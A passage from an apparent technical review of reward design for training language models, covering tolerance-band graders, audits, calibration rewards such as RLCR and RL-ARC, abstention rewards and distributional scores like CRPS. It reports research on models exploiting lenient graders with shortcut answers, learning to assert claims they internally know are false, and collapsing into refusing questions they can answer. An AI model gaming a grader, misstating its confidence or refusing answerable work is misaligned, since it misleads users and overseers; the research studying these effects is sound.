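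Varying the inputs can also cause grading mistakes when the tolerance is fixed. In the *MKEvolve* tests, making the inputs of a matrix multiplication ten times larger increased the rounding error of a correct program about a hundredfold, from around 0.0002 to 0.02. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 would accept the program on the original inputs and reject it on the larger ones. Scaling the inputs down shrinks the error, which can let wrong programs pass. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests each program on the original inputs and on versions multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, so both effects are possible. Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the error by the size of the correct output, which avoids the problem unless that output is zero.

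*CUDA-L1* found the usual five random inputs insufficient and uses 1,000 instead. If a stale result has a 90% chance of passing on each input, it passes all five 59% of the time and almost never passes all 1,000. But a correct program that exceeds the tolerance on one input in a thousand passes all five 99.5% of the time and all 1,000 only 37% of the time. A grader that tests many inputs therefore needs a slightly wider band or a rule that allows a few misses.

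### Audits

A designer can also check some of the accepted answers with a better grader. Egashira and colleagues used an exact grader on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the exact grader on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the harm from errors that had stalled training. Preventing collapse from the "python" trigger required using it on every second step.

Moya and colleagues use audits more directly. When an audit finds that an accepted response is wrong, an extra update makes such responses less likely. They remove the part of this update that would change the overall acceptance rate, so that correct responses replace the wrong ones. In the digit task, auditing every accepted response raised accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. Audits examine only accepted responses, so they can't recover correct ones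 that the grader rejected, and an auditor that is too strict would add false rejections.

There is a proof that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether a grader is accepting wrong answers, since the rewards look the same either way. With tolerance bands, though, the information needed to tell is often available, because the grader calculates the size of the error before reducing it to a 0 or a 1. The proof doesn't cover a record that keeps the size of the error. On the pendulum problem, rounding would produce a cluster of errors near zero, and the small-swing formula would produce one at −3%. Logging the errors takes almost no extra work and doesn't cause any answers to be rejected.

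This works on derivation tasks with accurate references. On an estimation task, even the best possible answers are scattered around the reference, so a shortcut that is off by 3% is indistinguishable from them. Auditing such a task requires better measurements or inspecting the model's reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi, only seven studies have tested any defence against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

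## What happens to stated confidence and hedging?

A binary reward depends only on whether the grader accepts the answer, by exact match or within a tolerance band, and not on how sure the model was or said it was. Suppose a model solves one problem with a method that works 99% of the time, and on another picks one of ten plausible values and happens to be right. Both answers receive a reward of 1, and both would have received 0 if they had been wrong.

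If the model states its confidence in its response, training with a binary reward may raise the stated confidence. The update reinforces every token of an accepted attempt, including the words "95% sure". Confident attempts are probably right more often than doubtful ones, so training reinforces them more often. A wrong answer receives the same reward whether the model states 95% or 20% confidence, so overconfidence brings no extra penalty.

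In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After ordinary RLVR, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly. The researchers asked it how confident it was in each answer, sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. This average, called expected calibration error, was 0.37, which is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by claiming certainty every time. The stated confidence was also no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

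### Paying for honest confidence

Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that dates from 1950 and was first used for weather forecasts.

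If the answer has a chance $p$ of being accepted, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last form shows that the model can earn at most $p^2$, and only by stating its true chance of success. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best answer is still the one most likely to be accepted, as it is under the binary reward without the penalty.

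In the earlier example with four possible values, an answer of 150 had a 65% chance of being within a band of 10. Stating a confidence of 0.65 earns 0.4225 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.30. Switching to 140, which passes 47% of the time, earns at most 0.22 on average. A stated confidence of 0 earns 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it works like an abstention.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score charges $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Honest confidence is still best for any given answer, but the expected reward becomes

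$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The expected reward is −0.19 when $p$ is 0.5, and it stays below zero until $p$ reaches about 0.65. A model whose best answer has an even chance of being correct would get a higher expected reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

The general condition compares two effects of making an answer slightly more likely to be right. Let $\lambda$ be the reward for a correct answer and $S(p, c)$ the penalty when the model honestly states $p$. The expected reward rises with $p$ only if

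$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda.$$

For the Brier score, the left side is $1 - 2p$, which is never more than 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a larger correctness reward shrinks the range of $p$ where the problem occurs but never eliminates that range.

With a correctness reward of 1, RLCR only just meets the condition. The expected reward, $p^2$, is nearly flat near zero, so raising the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003, compared with 0.01 under a plain binary reward. Damani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation when they compute advantages, so these differences stay small. Che, Yuan and colleagues recommend a correctness reward above 1 for this reason in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). With a reward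 of 2, the same improvement adds 0.0103.

### RLCR's effect on accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained models with RLCR on HotpotQA and on 15,000 math problems. They kept only math problems with numerical answers because grading errors on other formats could make training unstable. They tested each model on similar questions and on unrelated datasets.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
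|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On questions similar to the training questions, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point and made the stated confidence much more reliable. On other datasets, its calibration error was 0.21 to 0.25, about half of RLVR's but still large. RLVR also lowered the calibration error on similar questions, probably because the model became right more often while remaining almost always confident. On unrelated datasets, where accuracy improved less, RLVR made calibration worse.

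Changing the reward reduced the error much more than changing the prompt did. On HotpotQA, asking the RLVR model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

For one narrow domain, an alternative is to train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. On mathematics, the second model had the same calibration error as RLCR and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On other datasets its calibration error was higher, at 0.27 to 0.33 depending on the training method. This approach also requires running two large models.

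### RL-ARC

A correct answer can come from bad reasoning, and RLCR then rewards high confidence in it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers, a confidence $q$ in the answer and a confidence $s$ in the reasoning. They subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(q - s)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,s^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

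The grader never checks the reasoning, so the model learns about $s$ only from whether the answer was right. Used together, the two penalties also make it optimal to understate confidence in the answer. If both weights are $\lambda$, the best value is

$$q = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda\,p(1-p)},$$

so with $\lambda = 1$ a model with a 65% chance of success should state 53%. Some understatement may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident.

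Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics datasets and six others.

| Model | Method | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
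| Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | RLVR | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC had a lower calibration error than RLCR in every comparison and recovered part of the accuracy that RLCR lost. The table also shows that RLCR can reduce accuracy more than the original experiments suggested. The Llama model lost 7.4 points on mathematics. The mathematics tests included difficult competition problems, where the flat part of the $p^2$ curve would matter most, but nobody has tested whether that explains the loss.

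The understatement built into the formula doesn't fully explain the improvement either. With only one of the penalties, stating confidence honestly is still optimal, yet using only the penalty on wrong answers cut Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on the other datasets from 0.20 to 0.15. Perhaps training the model to be less confident in its reasoning also makes it less confident in its answers.

### Confidence depends on the band

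None of these experiments used a wide tolerance band. With a band, $p$ is the probability that the answer falls inside it, so widening the band raises the calibrated confidence even if the model's answers get no closer to the true value.

One hypothetical model estimates a quantity, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. A second model derives its answer exactly but has a 5% chance of having used the wrong formula, which would put the answer far off.

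| Band | Honest confidence, estimate | Honest confidence, derivation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 16% | 95% |

If two models are each within 10% of the correct answer 95% of the time, both should state 95% confidence under a 10% band, even if only one is reliable enough for a user who needs an answer within 1%. A stated confidence is therefore meaningful only together with its band. If the training data mix tolerances, as *MedCalc-Bench* does, the prompt should specify which tolerance applies.

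The band also changes how to check a model for contradictions. Damani and colleagues add up the confidence a model gives to different answers to the same question across several attempts. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be at most 100%, but on unfamiliar datasets it was often higher. With a tolerance band, more than one answer can pass, so accurate confidences can total more than 100%. In the four-value example, the accurate confidences for 140 and 150 add up to 112%, because both answers pass when the true value is 140 or 150.

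RLCR trains a model to predict whether the grader will accept its answer, even when the grader is wrong. For a pendulum released at 40 degrees, the small-swing formula gives a period that is 3% too short. A grader with a 5% tolerance band always accepts that answer, so a model that uses the formula should state full confidence in it. If a grader rejects 14% of correct answers because of their format and the model can't tell which ones, the model should never state more than 86% confidence.

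Combining the Brier penalty with partial credit creates another problem. If $r$ is a credit between 0 and 1 and the reward is $r - (q - r)^2$, the best confidence is the average credit $m$, and the expected reward is then

$$m - \operatorname{Var}(r).$$

With a binary reward the variance is $p(1-p)$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$ as before. With partial credit, answers with the same average credit can have different variances, so the penalty is no longer neutral. An answer that earns full credit 60% of the time and nothing otherwise has an average credit of 0.6 but an expected reward of 0.36, while an answer that always earns half credit has an expected reward of 0.5. The calibration penalty therefore favours the second answer even though its average credit is lower. A designer can avoid this by giving partial credit for the answer but scoring the confidence against a separate yes-or-no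 test, such as whether the answer is within 1% of the true value.

### Five ways to hedge

A model with an uncertain estimate can also hedge in the answer itself. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to 90 and a 50% probability to 110.

| Form of hedging | Example | What would reward it | Evidence from trained language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central value | "100" | A band of 10 or more, or squared error | Mostly theory |
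| Range | "90 to 110" | A grader that searches the text for the reference, or a lenient language-model judge | Theory only |
| Several answers | "90 or 110" | A grader that accepts a match with any of the answers | Theory only |
| Round number | "100" for an estimate of 98.6 | A band wide enough to absorb the rounding, or exact match if references are usually round | Theory only |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | A reward that pays more for abstaining than for a wrong answer | Measured |

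Tolerance bands most directly encourage a model to hedge by giving a central value, for the reasons given in the section on the best answer. No published study seems to have measured a language model learning to answer between two candidates. The closest evidence is indirect. Egashira and colleagues' runs with one-sided bands lost accuracy, which is consistent with answers shifting towards the middle of the accepted range.

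The score for a range or list depends on how the grader extracts the answer. If it takes the last number, "90 to 110" and "90 or 110" both count as 110, so the model gains nothing by hedging. If it tries to convert the whole boxed answer to a number, both fail. Language-model graders need an explicit rule. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such grader, xVerify, which compares only the final answer when a response contains several and marks the response wrong if that answer is unclear. Without a rule like this, a grader may sometimes accept a hedged answer. Che and colleagues note that the incentive to state honest confidence weakens in proportion to how often that happens.

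Rounding is the hardest hedge to detect because many textbook problems have round answers. A high share of round numbers in a model's answers is evidence of hedging only if it exceeds the share in the reference answers. Words such as "roughly" don't affect the reward when a rule-based grader checks only the number, so training neither encourages nor discourages them.

A model can also overstate its confidence by presenting a guess as a derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only the final answer teaches models to search for a value that fits and then verify it, because this earns more reward than giving up. The paper calls for a training experiment to test this.

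### Does scoring only accuracy cause guessing?

Under a binary reward, an abstention and a wrong answer both earn 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why language models keep stating falsehoods confidently after training. They show that, whatever the model believes, some answer has a chance above zero of being right, so giving it has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A tolerance band strengthens this incentive because a guess is more likely to pass.

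One proposed remedy for hallucination is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four models from late 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer comparing accuracy would reject it. When the question stated that an error would lose as many points as a right answer gained, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same reversal.

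At the higher stated penalties of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They guessed too often even when the prompt stated the penalty. Because the experiment tested only finished models, it can't show that binary rewards in training caused this.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation altogether. They argue that a language model continues patterns in text and has no internal basis for knowing when it lacks a fact. In their view, rewards can change how a model expresses falsehoods, but only an external system that checks claims can prevent them.

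The strong form of this objection doesn't fit the training results. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on unfamiliar datasets noticeably better than chance, without any external check. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found something similar in logic puzzles where training rewarded the model for an unproved claim. Even after the model had learned to make the claim when it was false, a simple classifier could still read the truth from its internal state. A weaker version is more plausible, since calibration errors above 0.2 on unfamiliar tasks show that this internal signal is far from complete.

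Other work questions how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that a binary reward can teach abstention if it checks the response against retrieved documents instead of a reference answer. Presumably an abstention passes because it makes no claim that the documents could contradict. A binary reward therefore discourages abstention only when it scores abstaining the same as being wrong.

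### Rewards for abstaining

The simplest abstention reward pays 1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Answering is worthwhile if $p - \lambda(1-p) > 0$, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. Here $p$ again depends on the width of the tolerance band. At a 50% threshold, the model whose errors have a standard deviation of 5% should answer under a 5% band and abstain under a 1% band. On a derivation task, it can learn to solve the problem and stop abstaining. On an estimation task with a band narrower than the unavoidable error, abstaining could permanently remain the best policy, even when a rough estimate would be useful.

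Researchers have tried several versions:

- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty of 1 and an adjustable reward for abstaining, on medical questions and competition mathematics.
- *TIAR* (2026) sets the abstention reward according to how often the model's attempts at the problem succeed. It falls from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. The threshold stays at 50%, but abstaining on a problem the model can't yet solve earns as much as solving it would.
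- *Abstain-R1* (2026) pays at least 0.3 for abstaining on unanswerable questions but −1 for abstaining on solvable ones, where a wrong answer gets 0. This discourages needless refusals, but on a solvable problem even a hopeless guess is better than admitting doubt.
- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) pays a fixed amount for stopping partway through the reasoning, so the model can also save computation.

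Bottman and Oblomkov tested abstention on grade-school mathematics with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. They gave one reward for a correct answer and another for "I don't know". Across all their tasks, no run collapsed if the average reward for an attempt was initially higher than the guaranteed reward for the alternative. On this task, that means the reward for "I don't know" must be less than about 70% of the reward for a correct answer. In some other settings, runs that narrowly missed this condition also avoided collapse, because the model improved quickly enough to make answering worthwhile.

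Abstention rewards can train a model to stop attempting questions it can answer when answering everything would lose points. Che and colleagues created this condition by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with an error penalty on a chosen mixture of easy and hard factual questions. Across 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability that it would attempt one fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

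The hard questions caused this collapse. In a control run that removed their reward signal, the model kept answering the easy ones. The model uses the same weights for all questions, so learning to refuse hard ones also made it refuse easy ones. Once it almost never answered, it rarely received the reward for a correct answer. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model didn't help, because its effect on the choice to answer fades at the same rate as the reward's. The average reward rose towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

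Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when answers are rare. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and the eighth is wrong, with an error penalty of 9. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would with a penalty of 1. A correct answer in its place would get +2.65. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, although the penalty of 9 was meant to make it answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

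Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and rewarding both correctness and accurate confidence, much as RLCR does. After training, the developer chooses a confidence threshold and hides answers that fall below it. On the same mixture of questions, the share of answers above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% for the smaller model, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended with 98% of answers above the threshold and 94% accuracy, though from a single run. The researchers read confidence from the model's internal state, not from its words, and the questions had short factual answers. The result may therefore not carry over directly to numeric tasks.

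## Can the reward pay for a range or a distribution instead of one number?

If a model answers 100 with 65% confidence under a band of 10, the user doesn't learn how far off the answer could be the other 35% of the time. On an estimation task, a range such as "90 to 110" or a full probability distribution would be more useful. If a grader gave a reward of 1 whenever a range contained the reference, the best answer would be a range wide enough to always contain it. Statisticians have long had scores that avoid this problem, and researchers have begun to train language models with them.

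### Scoring a range

The standard score for a range is the interval score, which Robert Winkler published in 1972. The designer chooses a confidence level $1 - \alpha$, and the model gives a lower end $l$ and an upper end $u$. If the true value is $y$, the score is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ l - y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ y - u).$$

Lower scores are better, so a reward would use $-S$. The first term increases with the width of the range, and the other two add a penalty proportional to how far the range misses the true value. For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit of a miss adds 20 to $S$. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasting, calls excessive width "cowardice" and missing the true value "recklessness".

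| Range | Score if the truth is 100 | Score if the truth is 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 to 110 | 20 | 60 |
| 99 to 101 | 2 | 222 |

Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the penalty, but subtracts 20 if the truth is well above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance that the truth lies above the range is more than 5%. The same holds at the lower end, so the best 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the interval score is essentially the only score for such ranges that treats both sides alike and doesn't change when every number shifts by the same amount. They also prove that, in practically relevant settings, no score can make the shortest 90% range the best answer.

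The interval score sets a confidence level and lets the model choose both the position and the width of its range, while a tolerance band lets it choose only the position. In the earlier example with probabilities of 35% for 100 and 65% for values from 140 to 160, a band of 10 favoured an answer of 150, which hides the chance that the truth is 100. The best 90% range runs from 100 to 160. The interval score also gives a higher reward for any narrower range that still contains the truth, which on a derivation task always gives the model an incentive to work out the exact answer.

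### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this idea to a full distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecast gives to values of $x$ or less. The score compares this curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the truth:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\bigr)^2 dx = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower is again better. The term $E|X - y|$ is the average distance from the truth, which grows if the forecast is off-centre or too wide. The other term gives back half the average distance between two draws, so the score doesn't charge a forecast in full for its spread. If the forecast is a single number, that term is zero and CRPS equals the absolute error.

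Suppose the truth is equally likely to be 90 or 110.

| Forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 10 |
| 90 for certain | 10 |
| 50% each on 90 and 110 | 5 |
| 50% each on 50 and 150 | 25 |

The honest forecast does best. CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so this holds for any beliefs the model might have.

### Paying each attempt for its contribution

A model doesn't have to write out a distribution to have one. If it answers the same question 12 times, the 12 numbers are draws from its distribution. Park and colleagues, whose squared-error results on solubility appeared earlier, built their Distribution-Aware Reward on this. It scores all $K$ attempts on a problem together with the negative CRPS:

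$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k |p_k - y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_k\sum_j |p_k - p_j|,$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction from attempt $k$. Each attempt then earns its marginal contribution, $R$ minus the value that $R$ would have without that attempt.

If the true value is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8, the average distance from the truth is 2 and the spread term is 20/18, or 1.11, so $R$ is −0.89. Removing only the 3 would lower $R$ to −1.00, and removing only the 4 or only the 8 would lower it to −1.25. The contributions of 3, 4 and 8 are therefore about 0.11, 0.36 and 0.36. This table compares these contributions with the rewards for squared error, using the standard group-relative advantage.

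| Prediction | Squared-error reward | Advantage | Contribution | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | +0.20 | 0.11 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | +1.11 | 0.36 | +0.71 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.31 | 0.36 | +0.71 |

Squared error discourages the 8 because it is furthest from the true value. The new reward reinforces the 8 because it is the only prediction above the true value, and discourages the 3 because it adds little to what the 4 already covers.

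Rewards that score each attempt separately, which Park and colleagues call pointwise, reduce the spread of a model's answers. Under squared error, the variance between attempts adds to the expected error, so training removes it no matter how uncertain the true value is. Other pointwise rewards have the same effect, because a model that varies its answers gets only the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the reward for the best single answer.

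On a derivation task, the new reward also favours a single answer, because CRPS is at its minimum, zero, only when every attempt is right. If the correct answer is 100 and four attempts are 100, 100, 97 and 103, each correct attempt contributes 0.29 and each near miss −0.04.

### What the reward improved

Park and colleagues first tested the reward on an artificial task with a known distribution. It gave the best rank correlation among the language-model methods, but a conventional ensemble of networks designed for bell curves had a lower error.

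They then trained Qwen3-4B on five real datasets. The model predicted a program's running time or memory use from its source code, or a molecule's chemical property from its text encoding. It made 12 attempts per problem in training and wrote no reasoning. In the tests, its final prediction was the average of 32 attempts.

| Task | Measure | Supervised training | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
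|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Memory use | Rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Solubility | Typical error | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy | Typical error | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity | Typical error | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

The new reward did best on every task, although the gain on solubility was not statistically significant. Uni-Mol, a specialised model that uses the molecule's three-dimensional shape, still had lower errors on all three chemical properties. Part of the improvement may come from more varied attempts. Adding a bonus for variation to the squared-error reward cut the error on hydration energy to 2.388, most of the way to the new reward's 2.360, but it didn't help on running time.

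The larger difference was in calibration. Park and colleagues built a 90% range from each model's attempts and measured how far its coverage, the share of the time it contained the true value, was from 90%. The average gap was 15 percentage points after supervised training, 42 after the squared-error reward and 3 after the new reward. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so a gap of 42 means the ranges contained the true value only about half the time.

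All three figures were calculated after recalibration, which rescales the spread of a model's answers to fit its errors. Recalibration can't help much when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. On the memory task, the model trained with the squared-error reward had a spread of 0.002 bytes and an average error of about 29,800 bytes.

Without recalibration, the model's attempts after training with the new reward also varied much too little. If they reflected the model's real uncertainty, their standard deviation would be about as large as the typical error of their average. It was only between an eighth and a third of that error (0.255 on solubility, 0.311 on hydration energy and 0.128 on lipophilicity). The spread was larger than after training with the squared-error reward on all five datasets, but smaller than after supervised training on four of them. On running time, the supervised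 model also had a better CRPS (0.307 against 0.339), but the model trained with the new reward did better when the worst 2% of cases were left out.

Park and colleagues found a similar result when they counted how often the truth lay between a model's lowest and highest attempt on the running-time task. The new reward raised this share from 37.7% to 53.6%. If the truth and the 12 attempts were all drawn from the same distribution, the truth would be the lowest or highest of the 13 values only 2 times in 13, so the share would be 85%. A user who treats the raw spread of this model's attempts as its uncertainty would therefore be overconfident.

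### How GRPO can undo a proper score

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be partly responsible. Suppose, for example, that attempts are graded with the interval score, and all attempts on a problem give similar 90% ranges except one that is wider by one unit at each end. The wider range scores 2 points worse if the truth lies inside the ranges and 18 points better if it lies outside. These amounts balance when the truth falls outside 10% of the time, as they should for a 90% range.

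Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 2 points and 18, just as it removed the error penalty of 9 in the abstention example. The two cases then balance only when the true value falls outside the range half the time, so a reward meant to produce 90% ranges produces 50% ranges instead.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out the division in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* for essentially this reason. Park and colleagues kept it, which let them use the same settings on datasets with very different units. They prove that rewarding each attempt for its contribution doesn't bias training, but their proof doesn't cover the division. Their formula also slightly undervalues spread when there are few attempts. With 12 attempts, the spread term averages 11/12 of its proper size.

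### A model that predicts speed

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B read two GPU kernels and predict how much faster one is than the other. In every attempt, the model wrote out a distribution, assigning a probability to each of eight speed bins that ran from much slower to more than four times faster. An accurate forecast could save the time it takes to compile and run every candidate.

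The basic reward was 1 if the predicted bin was right and 0 otherwise. Two other rewards added 1 minus a penalty for the whole distribution:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{b=1}^{8}(p_b - o_b)^2, \qquad \text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7}(F_k - O_k)^2.$$

Here $p_b$ is the probability of bin $b$, $o_b$ is 1 for the correct bin and 0 for the others, and $F_k$ and $O_k$ are the running totals of $p$ and $o$ up to bin $k$. The Brier penalty does not depend on the order of the bins, whereas CRPS penalizes probability more heavily the further it is from the correct bin.

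The test used 480 kernels. Khan and colleagues measured calibration error, which is the gap between the predicted and real speedups. They also measured how much of the best available speedup a search would find if it ran only the kernels the model ranked highest. These are the changes from the untrained model.

| Reward | Calibration error (0.441 before) | Forecast error (0.643 before) | Speedup found (82.9% before) | Reasoning length |
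|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −0.031 | +0.118 | −1.3 points | −812 tokens |
| Correctness and CRPS | −0.025 | +0.100 | −1.1 points | +184 tokens |
| Correctness and Brier | −0.106 | +0.130 | +2.1 points | −982 tokens |

Brier training improved calibration most, although the resulting error of 0.335 is still large. The gain in the speedup found is less certain, because the untrained model's score varied by 3.9 points between repeated tests. Even so, when Khan and colleagues used the Brier-trained model to screen four times as many kernels with the same number of GPU measurements, the search matched or beat an ordinary one on four of six tasks.

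Forecast error rose under all three rewards, probably because all three include the correctness term. Like any exact-match reward, that term favours the most likely bin, but choosing a central bin tends to give a lower forecast error because the error measures distance.

It is more surprising that CRPS didn't beat Brier, since CRPS uses the order of the bins. Khan and colleagues call the result unexpected and don't test an explanation. The size of the penalty may be the reason. If the model is unsure between two neighbouring bins and gives the correct one a probability of $p$, the Brier penalty is $(1-p)^2$ and the CRPS penalty is $(1-p)^2/7$. For this kind of doubt, which is the most common, the CRPS penalty is therefore one seventh the size of the Brier penalty, while the correctness reward is the same. This would explain why the CRPS run was so close to the correctness-only run on calibration,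 forecast error and speedup found. Training with the CRPS term multiplied by seven would test this explanation.

Chance and short training could also have played a part, since the model trained for only 20 iterations and the repeated tests don't show how much results vary between training runs. Turtel and colleagues found that the choice of proper score can matter even when the best answer is the same. They trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to give probabilities for yes-or-no news events under five proper scores. Its calibration error fell from 0.110 to between 0.043 and 0.057 with four of them, but only to 0.095 with the fifth, which is sensitive mainly to forecasts near 50%. Most of these results come from one training run each.

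The two CRPS experiments don't contradict each other, because Park and colleagues compared CRPS with rewards for single numbers, while Khan and colleagues compared it with another score for distributions. Outside language models, in *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026), reinforcement learning with CRPS improved a weather model's ten-day score by about 3% and reduced the error of its average forecast by about 1.6%, compared with no such training.

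### How well models state numeric uncertainty today

Most language models have had no training of this kind, and they tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models to estimate 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a certain combination of medical conditions. The models chose a type of distribution and gave its parameters. The paper divides each model's CRPS by that of a simple calculation from five real data points, such as five patients, so a ratio above 1 means that the model did worse than the calculation.

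| Model | Salaries | Health | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |

Models were often no more accurate when they stated less uncertainty. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the silver supply deficit in 2025. The models could search a collection of news articles. None came close to 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 79.1%, xAI's Grok 4 reached 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. GPT-5.4's coverage fell to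 68.2% when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level.

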